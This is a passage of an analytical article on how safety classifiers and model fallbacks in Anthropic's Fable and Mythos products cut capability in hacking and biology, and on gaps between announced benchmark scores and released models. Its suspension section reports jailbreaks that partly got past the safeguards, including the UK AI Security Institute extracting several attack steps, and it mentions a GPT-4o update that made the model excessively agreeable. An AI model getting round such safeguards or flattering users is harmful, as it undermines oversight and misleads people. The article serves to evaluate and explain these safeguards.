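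| SWE-bench Verified (easier software repairs) | 5 | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

The gaps in the first three rows are too small to be meaningful. In the other three rows, the same model scores higher each time, and the largest gap comes from the most careful test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times and Fable 5.1 fifteen times on each of the benchmark's 66 tasks, and each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The standard error of the difference is about √(1.6² + 2²), or 2.6 points, so the gap is about two standard errors wide. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. The true gap could plausibly be between almost nothing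 and 10 points.

The 3-point gap for version 5 is weaker evidence, because the benchmark's public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, which would put it level with Mythos 5. But classifiers can only reduce Fable's capability, so any gap they cause would be in this direction, and finding such a gap three times makes chance a less convincing explanation.

Safety filters can affect even a general test of command-line work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes tasks in computational biology and in making graphics chips run faster, either of which might set off a filter meant for something else. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and finished on Opus 4.8.

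### Rare triggers and the loss of a whole field

Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also said that they stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tests. Both statements can be true, and a simple formula shows how. If f is the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, then

product score = (1 − f) × full score + f × fallback score.

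Suppose the full model scores 80% on some general test and the fallback scores 70%. If the classifiers flag 5% of the tasks, the product scores 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 70 = 79.5%, a difference too small to notice. On the Firefox attack test from the previous section, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The product would score about 93.5% on that test if the classifiers flagged 5% of the trials, and 8.8% if they flagged all of them.

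The share of sessions flagged in a person's own field matters more to them than the overall share. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 sessions involve security work that the classifiers always flag, and the classifiers also flag 2% of the other 980. About 40 sessions, or 4% of the total, would be flagged, which is under Anthropic's figure. Most customers would see a fallback about once in 50 sessions, but someone who analyses compiled malware for a living would see one in every session.

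The formula wrongly assumes that flagged tasks resemble the rest. Anthropic published the numbers needed to check this on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and the flagged share was 20.9%. The formula predicts 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9% for Fable 5, which is 1.1 points below Mythos 5. Fable 5 actually scored 84.3%, which is 3.7 points below.

An exact version of the formula uses only the flagged tasks:

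gap = f × (full score on flagged tasks − fallback score on flagged tasks).

Dividing 3.7 by 0.209 gives a loss of about 18 points on the flagged trials, more than three times the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole test. One likely reason is that the newer model is furthest ahead on the tasks that look most like hacking. The handover could also lower scores, because Opus 4.8 has to finish work that another model planned. The estimate is rough, since each score could easily be off by a point or two.

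The same formula gives a minimum for Terminal-Bench 4.0. A task can lose at most 100 points, so if the 5.1-point gap is real, the classifiers interfered with at least 5.1% of Fable 5.1's trials, and probably a good deal more.

### Hacking

Anthropic doesn't publish Fable's scores on hacking tests. It says its classifiers fire consistently across all of them, which makes Fable 5.1's performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The best estimate of the gap therefore comes from comparing Mythos with Opus 4.8. In the OSS-Fuzz test in the table, a model gets about 830 starting points in open-source programs and must find a flaw without hints and then exploit it. The table also includes Opus 5, released between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for comparison.

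| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, full working attacks | 98.0% | 52.4% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz, found at least a crash | 78.7% | 79.4% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model took full control | 17 | 4 | none |

With Opus 4.8 standing in for Fable 5.1, the gap is 89 points on Firefox and 17 points on finding crashes. Opus 4.8 is fairly good at finding weaknesses but poor at turning them into attacks. Anthropic saw the same pattern on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of them and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. A Fable customer whose requests triggered the classifiers would lose little ability to find weaknesses but nearly all ability to turn them into attacks.

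ExploitBench gives the most detailed picture of the classifiers at work. It presents 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and it awards up to 16 flags per flaw for stages on the way to a complete attack. When prompted to keep going, Mythos 5.1 captured 12.61 flags on average and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56. Fable 5's classifiers triggered in 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. An app that falls back to Opus 4.8 would therefore give it a run that the stronger model had already started, though Anthropic evidently found that this head start made little difference.

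Opus 4.8's scores may still overstate Fable's performance. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but the version that ordinary customers use has its own cyber filters, which are weaker than Fable's. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of simple offensive tasks with the default filters on, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. But a flagged Fable request could also have to pass Opus 4.8's filters, and an API developer without a fallback would score zero.

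The size of the gap also depends on which model Anthropic uses as the fallback. If Fable 5.1 handed hacking requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5 answered them all, the Firefox gap would be 46 points instead of 89. Anthropic instead uses the older Opus 4.8, which lets it conclude that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over a model that was already on sale.

### Biology

In June, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on most biology and chemistry requests, even those unrelated to weapons. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons questions. It widened the block because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because the model had become good at real laboratory problems. Its example was predicting whether a modified virus shell would assemble, which is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

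By September, Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 as its fallback for biology. Anthropic ran both models on the same life-science tests. If the classifiers flagged every task, a Fable customer would get Opus 5's results.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% | 9.1 |
| Gene activity mapped across tissue | 77.6% | 72.5% | 5.1 |
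| Designing protein sequences | 46.0% | 42.4% | 3.6 |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% | 3.5 |
| Effects of mutations on proteins | 49.3% | 47.7% | 1.6 |
| Gene activity in single cells | 61.9% | 60.6% | 1.3 |
| Ranking protein designs for testing | 49.3% | 48.0% | 1.3 |
| Data analysis that experts could solve | 90.3% | 91.4% | −1.1 |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 77.2% | 80.0% | −2.8 |
| Data analysis that experts could not solve | 44.1% | 51.8% | −7.7 |

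The average gap is 1.4 points, and the fallback model did better on three of the ten tests. On this evidence, a biologist loses very little even if the filter fires every time. The gap is much smaller than the 89 points on Firefox, mostly because Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5.1 at biology.

The real loss may be larger for some people, because these tests consist of well-defined problems and Anthropic's strongest claims for the model concern open-ended research. In blinded comparisons in June, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Those were earlier Opus models, though, and the judges worked for the company. The loss for biologists was also larger in June, when the fallback was Opus 4.8. On the data-analysis problems that experts could not solve, Opus 4.8 scored 40% and Mythos 5 scored 46.1%.

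### Harmless work that the filters catch

Lowering a safety classifier's threshold catches more attackers but also flags more harmless users. Because harmless users are far more numerous, they will make up most of those flagged, even by a good classifier. For example, if one session in 1,000 is an attack and the classifier flags 40 in 1,000, then 39 of those 40 are harmless even if it catches every attack.

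Anthropic set Fable 5's thresholds low so that it could release the model sooner. It admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. Anthropic later defended itself by pointing out that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad.

The block could extend to work that isn't an attack, such as the ProgramBench benchmark, which requires rebuilding a program from its compiled file. In June, Anthropic published no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because working out what a compiled program does fell within the blocked category. In September, it published scores for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Either the newer classifiers allowed the work or Anthropic ran these tests without them.

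Fable 5.1's classifiers are more precise than Fable 5's. To test them, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 customers and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the difference from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1's greater hacking ability, which it thinks justifies a wider safety margin.

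Anthropic defines false positives more narrowly than a customer would, counting a block as a mistake only if the classifier wasn't meant to block that kind of request. Looking for flaws in a compiled program to report them to its maker is legitimate work, but the classifier is meant to block it, so a block on a researcher's request for help with it counts as correct. The classifiers' error rates will therefore tend to understate how much legitimate work they block.

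In his post on Opus 5, which has the same rule, thezvi points out that the rule favours software makers who share only their compiled programs. Outside researchers can use the model to search open-source code for flaws but not closed products, so people who rely on closed products lose the benefit. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. That is true of a company checking its own software, but less true of independent researchers, who find many of the flaws in other people's software.

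Business customers cannot adjust these safeguards themselves. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes them as a control that companies depend on but don't operate. A hospital's security team might reasonably want a looser threshold for its own staff, but it has to ask Anthropic for one.

Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on several measures in Anthropic's standard tests for bad behaviour when the fallbacks were switched on, because some of the older models it falls back to are less well behaved. Anthropic considers the effect minor because the fallback models are also less capable of helping with anything dangerous.

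### A safeguard that users would not have seen

Fable 5's filter on frontier AI development replaced the hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew within two days of the launch. Both were meant to keep Claude from helping competitors with a narrow set of tasks, such as building the systems that feed data to a model in training, linking large numbers of chips together, or designing the chips. Anthropic worried that other developers would use Claude to build equally powerful models without equally strong safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the filter also restricts people who ignore the terms. Anthropic expected the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected.

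The first version changed the model's abilities while it ran, which was hard to do without side effects. Early prototypes made Mythos 5 repeatedly fail at its reasoning and produce output that looked like distress. Anthropic says the launched version did not have these effects.

That first version would have been the hardest safeguard in this section to detect from outside. A customer who is notified of every fallback can work out f for her own work from the notices and decide whether to look for another product. If her answers got worse without notice, she could only conclude that the model isn't very good at the task. An outside group testing Fable on AI engineering would have made the same mistake and published a low score as a fact about the model. Anthropic's replacement fixed this, although affected customers still don't get the stronger model's help.

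### Who gets the less restricted model

Anthropic released its strongest models to vetted users first. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. The same partners were the first to get Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic said it would add others in consultation with the US government.

"Mythos" refers to more than one configuration, because Anthropic relaxes the filters one field at a time. The table shows the arrangement for version 5.1, as Anthropic described it in September.

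| Configuration | Hacking filters | Biology filters | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | On | On | Anyone |
| Mythos 5.1 for life sciences | On | Relaxed | Vetted researchers |
| Mythos 5.1 for security | Relaxed | On | Vetted security workers |
| Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's hacking tests | Off | Off | Anthropic |

A vetted biologist therefore has the same 89-point gap on Firefox attacks as a member of the public. This is a sensible way to limit risk, since designing proteins doesn't require breaking into browsers.

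Anthropic vets security workers through its Cyber Verification Program. When Fable 5.1 came out, the programme didn't yet include Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic recommended Opus 5 for approved customers in the meantime. Opus 5 scored 52.4% on the Firefox test, far above Fable's 8.8% but 46 points below Mythos 5.1. Claude Security, the code-scanning tool for large customers, did run on Mythos 5.1 from the start.

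A vetting scheme only helps people who join it before they need it. In July 2026, intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. thezvi understood from the reports that its defenders had tried to respond using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, without the exemption that the Cyber Verification Program offers. He found this baffling and blamed Hugging Face. That criticism is reasonable for a technology company with an obvious interest in security, but many victims of break-ins will be hospitals and small firms that have never heard of the programme and will discover the filter during an emergency. Anthropic's rules treat responding to an attack as benign, so the classifiers should let most of that work through. They may not do so reliably, because defenders often have to examine the attacker's own code.

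Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability) for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for misuse visible only across many requests. It says it will not train models on this data, and it logs each time a person views it. A law firm or clinic whose rules forbid outside storage therefore can't use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whatever the classifiers would allow.

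OpenAI also restricts hacking ability by customer, using both filters and further training. Axios reported in September that the company would limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced requests. The weights behind the public version have the skill, so this part of the gap comes from restrictions on the same model. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a related model with further training, to its most trusted security customers. It answers some requests that public Astra refuses, and OpenAI says its answers are also better because of the further training. To separate the two gains, OpenAI would have to publish scores on the same test for public Astra, Astra with its filters relaxed, and GPT-6 Cyber.

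Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September 2026. Unlike the Fable arrangement, this kind of launch leaves people outside the first group with an older model, rather than a filtered version of the new one, until the new one goes on general sale.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June 2026 and soon afterwards suspended access to both. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), the US Commerce Department had enforced export controls on the model after research at Amazon, and the suspension lasted 19 days because of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The models returned on 1 July, so the suspension must have begun around 12 June.

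The government was concerned about a small part of what the model could do, but every customer lost access to all of it. Anthropic's next-best public model, Opus 4.8, scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80% for Fable 5. On the hardest part of the FrontierCode programming benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Fable 5 scored 29.3%. Programmers with no interest in hacking therefore lost far more performance from the suspension than from the classifiers, which had lowered the SWE-bench Pro score by 0.3 points.

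Anthropic defended its safeguards, saying that government bodies, outside companies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking them before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills at once. It added that no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Its other evidence mostly supports this account. In a public contest that offered rewards for breaking very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. But the contestants had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks as a serious criminal might.

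The UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours it had obtained answers to single questions about hacking, and after about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. When Fable 5 went on sale, the institute was still testing and could not yet reliably extract a complete long attack. The 89-point gap applies to a customer who doesn't try to evade the filters, and it would be smaller for a skilled and patient attacker. The safeguards may therefore withhold more from an honest user than from a determined criminal, although in these tests even experts recovered only part of what the classifiers block.

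When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that it allows some security-related requests, monitors others and blocks the rest (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Monitoring suits the many ambiguous requests better than blocking, because the customer gets the full model's answer and the company can still act later if a pattern of misuse appears.

Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, with five levels from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack and how easily other people could find it. A shared scale might have made the June dispute easier to settle, because a government has less reason to stop the whole product if it can distinguish a jailbreak that unlocks one minor task from one that unlocks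 everything. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

Quartz (2026) reported that the episode also led Anthropic to offer designated US government partners expanded early access to future models that significantly advance what AI can do. Those partners will be able to test some configurations before any version of the model is public.

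## Announced benchmark scores and what users receive

Anthropic gave two Terminal-Bench scores when it launched Claude Fable 5.1, one for the filtered product and one for the unfiltered model. Most launch tables give a single score for each model, and customers have to read the notes to learn which configuration produced it. Often, few customers use that configuration. In two well-known cases from 2025, the score came from a different model than the one released.

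### How a launch table is made

To produce one score in a launch table, the developer first picks a snapshot, a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. It then sets the effort level, decides whether the model gets tools, chooses a scaffold and limits the context. Finally, it decides how many times to run each task and how to combine the results.

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds raises the expected benchmark score. Averaging five attempts doesn't, because the average estimates how well a single attempt would do. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, which requires working out what a compiled program does. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. In its launch table, OpenAI reported the 88.0%, which is the fairer figure for a customer who asks once.

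Reporting the best result across effort levels can also raise a score. OpenAI's scores for Astra are "the maximum at any effort", so two rows of the same table may come from different settings. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from high effort, not max. Some of the gain from picking the highest result is luck. If five settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average. The settings actually differ, so the bias is usually smaller.

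### The summary table for Fable 5.1

The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 opens with a summary table. The standard settings are the final snapshot at max effort, with default sampling and a context window of no more than 1 million tokens, and scores are averaged over five trials. Several rows use different settings, and the details are spread over the following 30 pages.

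| Row | Score for "Fable 5.1/Mythos 5.1" | Departures from the standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual, Multimodal | 81.2, 89.1, 54.7 | None |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 56% (61%) | Claude Code as the scaffold; 15 trials for Fable, 10 for Mythos |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 52.6% | Claude Code as the scaffold; 10 trials |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without and with tools | 60.9%, 65.0% | Automatic thinking; at most 1 million tokens in total; no compaction |
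| OSWorld 2.0, partial and strict | 77.9, 41.7 | Fable's safeguards on; a zero wherever they intervened |
| HealthBench Professional | 62.1% | None marked in the table |
| GDPval-AA v2, AA-Briefcase | 1853, 1694 | Tests by Artificial Analysis |
| AutomationBench | 31.4 | Fallback models finished any task that the safeguards blocked |
| ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | 97.5%, 90.0% | None marked in the table |

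The column heading names both products, but only the Terminal-Bench 4.0 row gives each its own score, with Mythos in brackets. The other rows give a single score, which can belong to just one product. The OSWorld score, for example, is Fable's, and it includes zeros caused by the filters. Anthropic thinks the filters probably lowered the score, so a vetted Mythos customer might get slightly better results. Version 5 of the two products tied on an earlier form of this test, which suggests the difference is small.

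A few tests in the card used a configuration that no customer has. For its comparison of agent teams on ProgramBench, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 internally with the classifiers on and Opus 5 as the only fallback, whereas the product sends blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 took over for at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but it completed under 1% of all turns.

### What a subscriber can reproduce

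An API developer can reproduce most of the Fable column, because the same weights, effort setting and sampling defaults are available through the API. Anyone can download Claude Code, the scaffold used for both Terminal-Bench tests. Developers cannot reproduce the bracketed 61% without being vetted.

Subscribers have more trouble matching the effort settings and volume of work behind announced scores. On CursorBench, a set of programming tasks that the software company Cursor runs in its own commercial product, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at max effort and 68.0% at medium. A customer who never changes a medium default would get the performance measured by the lower score. Results on very long tasks are harder to match. In FrontierSWE v2, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on one task, which would probably exhaust a $20 plan's allowance.

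OpenAI's benchmark scores are less representative of its consumer product, partly because Plus subscribers don't get Astra in Chat. OpenAI also ran its tests in a research environment or through the API, which it warns in small type "may provide slightly different output from production ChatGPT" because the instructions and tools differ.

In its equivalent note, which is about safeguards, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 "reflects the model's underlying capabilities", while Fable 5.1 matches what the public gets. Google gave a similar warning in August 2025 in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, describing the version on sale as faster than the medal-winning one but weaker in mathematics.

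Differences in instructions also affect comparisons between companies. Astra scored 64.5% on FrontierCode's fuller set and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%, but OpenAI had given Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity. Unrequested changes lowered Fable 5.1's score at high effort, and Anthropic had left a similar instruction out of its official runs. OpenAI says that its wording resembles what Codex gives the model and that it did not tune the wording for the test. The 64.5% may fairly reflect Astra's performance in Codex, but a 0.9-point lead means little when only one model had the instruction.

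The choice of Claude product to compare against matters even more on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Astra scored 57.9%, ahead of Fable 5.1's 55.8% but behind Mythos 5.1's 60.9%. OpenAI listed only Fable, which is reasonable because Fable is the version on general sale, but OpenAI does not note whether Astra's safeguards were on. The ranking is uncertain anyway, because each Claude score has a standard error of about 2 points.

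OpenAI also retested Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical questions, and got 58.1% for Fable 5.1, while Anthropic had reported 62.1%. OpenAI used its own model as the grader and adjusted the scores for answer length. The 4-point difference is larger than many of the gaps companies advertise.

These tables also include losses, though. In some rows of OpenAI's table, Astra trails Fable 5.1, including on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Astra scores 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%.

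### o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored under 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

In April 2025, within days of o3 going on sale, Epoch ran an independent test, in which the model scored about 10%. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reported that OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* noted that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. A careful reader could have seen both numbers, but headlines reported the higher one.

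Epoch AI did not take part in OpenAI's runs. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's results may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more computation, or a different selection of problems. OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch used a later set of 290.

The selection of problems probably can't explain the whole difference. o3 solved about 29 of Epoch's 290 problems, or 10%. If the 290 included all of the older 180, which Epoch doesn't state, o3 would have scored at most 29/180, or 16%, on the older set. The remaining 9 points would have to come from the scaffold, the computation or the model itself.

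Differences in computation could account for much of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. Epoch raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025, to the current 1 million, because models kept reaching the old one. That implies a limit of about 100,000 tokens when Epoch tested o3. OpenAI never published the budget for its December run.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the model had also changed. The 15-point drop on FrontierMath therefore reflects changes in both weights and settings, so it is not a gap within a single model.

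FrontierMath's independence was also disputed because OpenAI had paid for its development. The funding became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3, and Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open about this. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 247 of the 300 problems in the main set, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Having the solutions doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, but it gave more reason than usual for an outside check of the company's 25% score.

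### The Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by showing visitors two anonymous answers to the same question and asking which they prefer. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and an experimental version of it took second place on the site behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this version was tuned for conversation and was not the one available to users.

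Meta had labelled the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had used the correct name, but Meta gave no warning that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. The site changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons.

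In those comparisons, the customised version won votes with answers that The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (2025) describes as consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. People often prefer such answers at a glance, even when the content is no better.

LMArena then tested the ordinary Maverick, which it could do because Meta had published the weights. According to AINews, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models. Meta replied that it often explores several variants and that the one in second place was optimised for chat. Because Meta had customised the model itself, the two versions almost certainly had different weights, so users could not have reproduced the second-place version by changing the settings of the Maverick they downloaded.

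### Deep Think at the mathematics olympiad

On 21 July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 of 42 points. The olympiad's coordinators graded its answers by the same rules they use for contestants, so the score is unusually reliable.

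Google released Deep Think to subscribers 11 days later. VentureBeat's *Google releases Olympiad medal-winning Gemini 2.5 Deep Think AI publicly* reports that the required plan cost $249.99 a month. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on Google's AI Studio, first announced that subscribers were getting the gold-medal model. He then corrected himself in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, calling it a faster variation optimised for daily use.

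Google said in its announcement that its gold-medal olympiad model takes hours to reason about a hard problem, while the version on sale answers faster and reaches bronze level on the 2025 problems. By Google's internal grading, the version on sale scored 61%, or about 26 of 42 points, compared with 83% for the gold-medal model. Google gave the gold-medal model to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

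Epoch AI tested the product by hand through the Gemini app. Google paid for the work, but Epoch controlled it. The product scored a record 29% on the main part of FrontierMath, but it failed all ten attempts at each of two harder problems from the 2024 olympiad. Epoch cautioned against concluding much from the 61% on the 2025 problems, because five of the six were easy or medium by olympiad standards and the sixth was too hard for every model.

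It is unclear whether the two versions share weights. Google's word "variation" could mean a shorter thinking time on the same model, further training, or both. If only the thinking time differs, the 22-point gap is between two settings of the same model.

### Cases from 2026

In 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test built on flaws in Chrome, in a run without the safeguards that apply to customers. It said in the same announcement that the released Astra would refuse to write even a proof of concept for an attack. OpenAI states the test condition plainly in the text, but a customer who saw only the score in the results table would overestimate what the product will do.

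The table lists this case with the others. It includes Muse Spark 1.3 because Meta published the model's scores at a max setting that was not yet on sale.

| Case | Announced | Available to the public | Same weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena | Second place | Below several older models | Almost certainly not |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025 olympiad | 35 of 42 points | About 26 points, by Google's grading | Unclear |
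| Muse Spark 1.3, DeepSWE | 75.4 at max effort | Xhigh at most on launch day; no score published | Probably |
| GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench | 100% without production safeguards | Refuses this kind of task | Probably |
| Claude 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 61%, in brackets | 56% | Yes |

In both cases where the weights are confirmed or nearly certain to have differed, the company tested one version and released another. The 2026 cases mostly involve settings or safeguards, which customers can in principle find out about and sometimes change.

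### Checking which model a company serves

Launch scores describe a model on the day of the test, but the same API model name can later refer to a different configuration. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes its filters, defaults or servers, from product drift, in which the name refers to a different model. In either case, an earlier test result may no longer apply, and readers can't tell this from the result alone.

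Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, propose a strict standard under which a model name is stable over a set of occasions if it leads to the same configuration every time, including the weights, instructions, filters and hardware. OpenAI attaches a code called the system fingerprint to API responses, which is the most detailed identifier that any provider offers. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded this fingerprint 69,600 times for six model names over two months. None of the names met their standard, including dated snapshots, which developers choose to avoid changes.

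This does not show that OpenAI swapped models or made them worse, because their definition of a new configuration includes changes to serving software, which may not affect the answers. But an outsider can't tell from a model's name whether an earlier score still applies. In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and withdrew it within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout.

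When a model's weights are public, outsiders can check more thoroughly what users receive. Many companies sell access to open models such as Llama, and some may save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised one, whose weights are stored with fewer digits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how an auditor must judge from samples whether the actual probability distribution of the provider's answers, P_actual(y | x), matches the promised one, P_spec(y | x).

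The auditor can run the published weights, send the same prompts to them and to the API, and compare the answers statistically. Suppose the reference model answers "7" in 60% of cases when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and the API in 40%. With 200 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by biases of this kind, which differ between models and show up in one-token answers that cost almost nothing.

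*One Token Is Enough* also cites an audit by Gao and colleagues, who found that a third of the Llama services they tested deviated from the reference weights. This is the strongest evidence that customers sometimes get something other than the model whose scores they read. But these services host other companies' models, so the finding doesn't show that developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic substitute models in their own APIs.

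A dishonest provider could try to recognise audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is designed to resist this. In a test of this type, the auditor scores the API's answer to a prompt with the reference model, then scores several of the reference model's own answers to the same prompt, and computes

u = share of the reference answers that score lower than the API's answer.

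If the API runs the promised model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If values bunch at one end over many prompts, the API is running something else. The auditor can use ordinary questions, which are harder for a provider to single out.

The same method doesn't work for Astra or Fable, because nobody outside the company has the weights to compare with. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a partial substitute, which tests whether a model's weights have changed since an earlier date by comparing the API's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Its experiments included live services. This method can catch a change after launch but can't show whether the model on sale on the first day was the one in the launch table.

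The best available way to check a closed model's announced scores is to repeat the benchmark on the public product. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science lists Opus 5 at 30.0% and Fable 5 at 21.4%, while Anthropic measured 29.0% and 24.7%. Those differences are within the noise, so the public results agree with Anthropic's at matching settings. When a company reserves its best settings for its own runs, repeating the benchmark reveals this only if the company publishes those settings.

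Customers who buy access through resellers, rather than from the developer, run a greater risk of getting a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass requests on to official models, often for people who can't afford the official service or live where it isn't available. It found significant differences in performance between these services and the official APIs. If a reseller supplies another model, its users could wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated its scores.

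### Misleading marketing or a fair statement of ability

In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus wrote that four months after the December demonstration, OpenAI had released several models with o3 in the name, but none could reliably do what the audience had seen. He compared the demonstration to Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed after its technology turned out not to work.

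That comparison goes too far. ARC Prize ran the o3 preview on puzzles it does not publish, so the December model did perform well, and OpenAI's FrontierMath results included the lower figure. But Marcus is right that customers could not buy the system OpenAI demonstrated. Many people probably took the announcement as a preview of the product, and OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by giving the cost per problem and saying that the model on sale might be different.

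The developers' best defence of announcing maximum scores is that researchers, governments and competitors need to know what a model can do when cost is no obstacle, and a score at a cheap default setting would not show that. Hacking tests have to run without the filters because they would otherwise measure the filters instead of the model. This defence works for Astra's ExploitBench score and Deep Think's olympiad result, since each company described the public version's limits at release.

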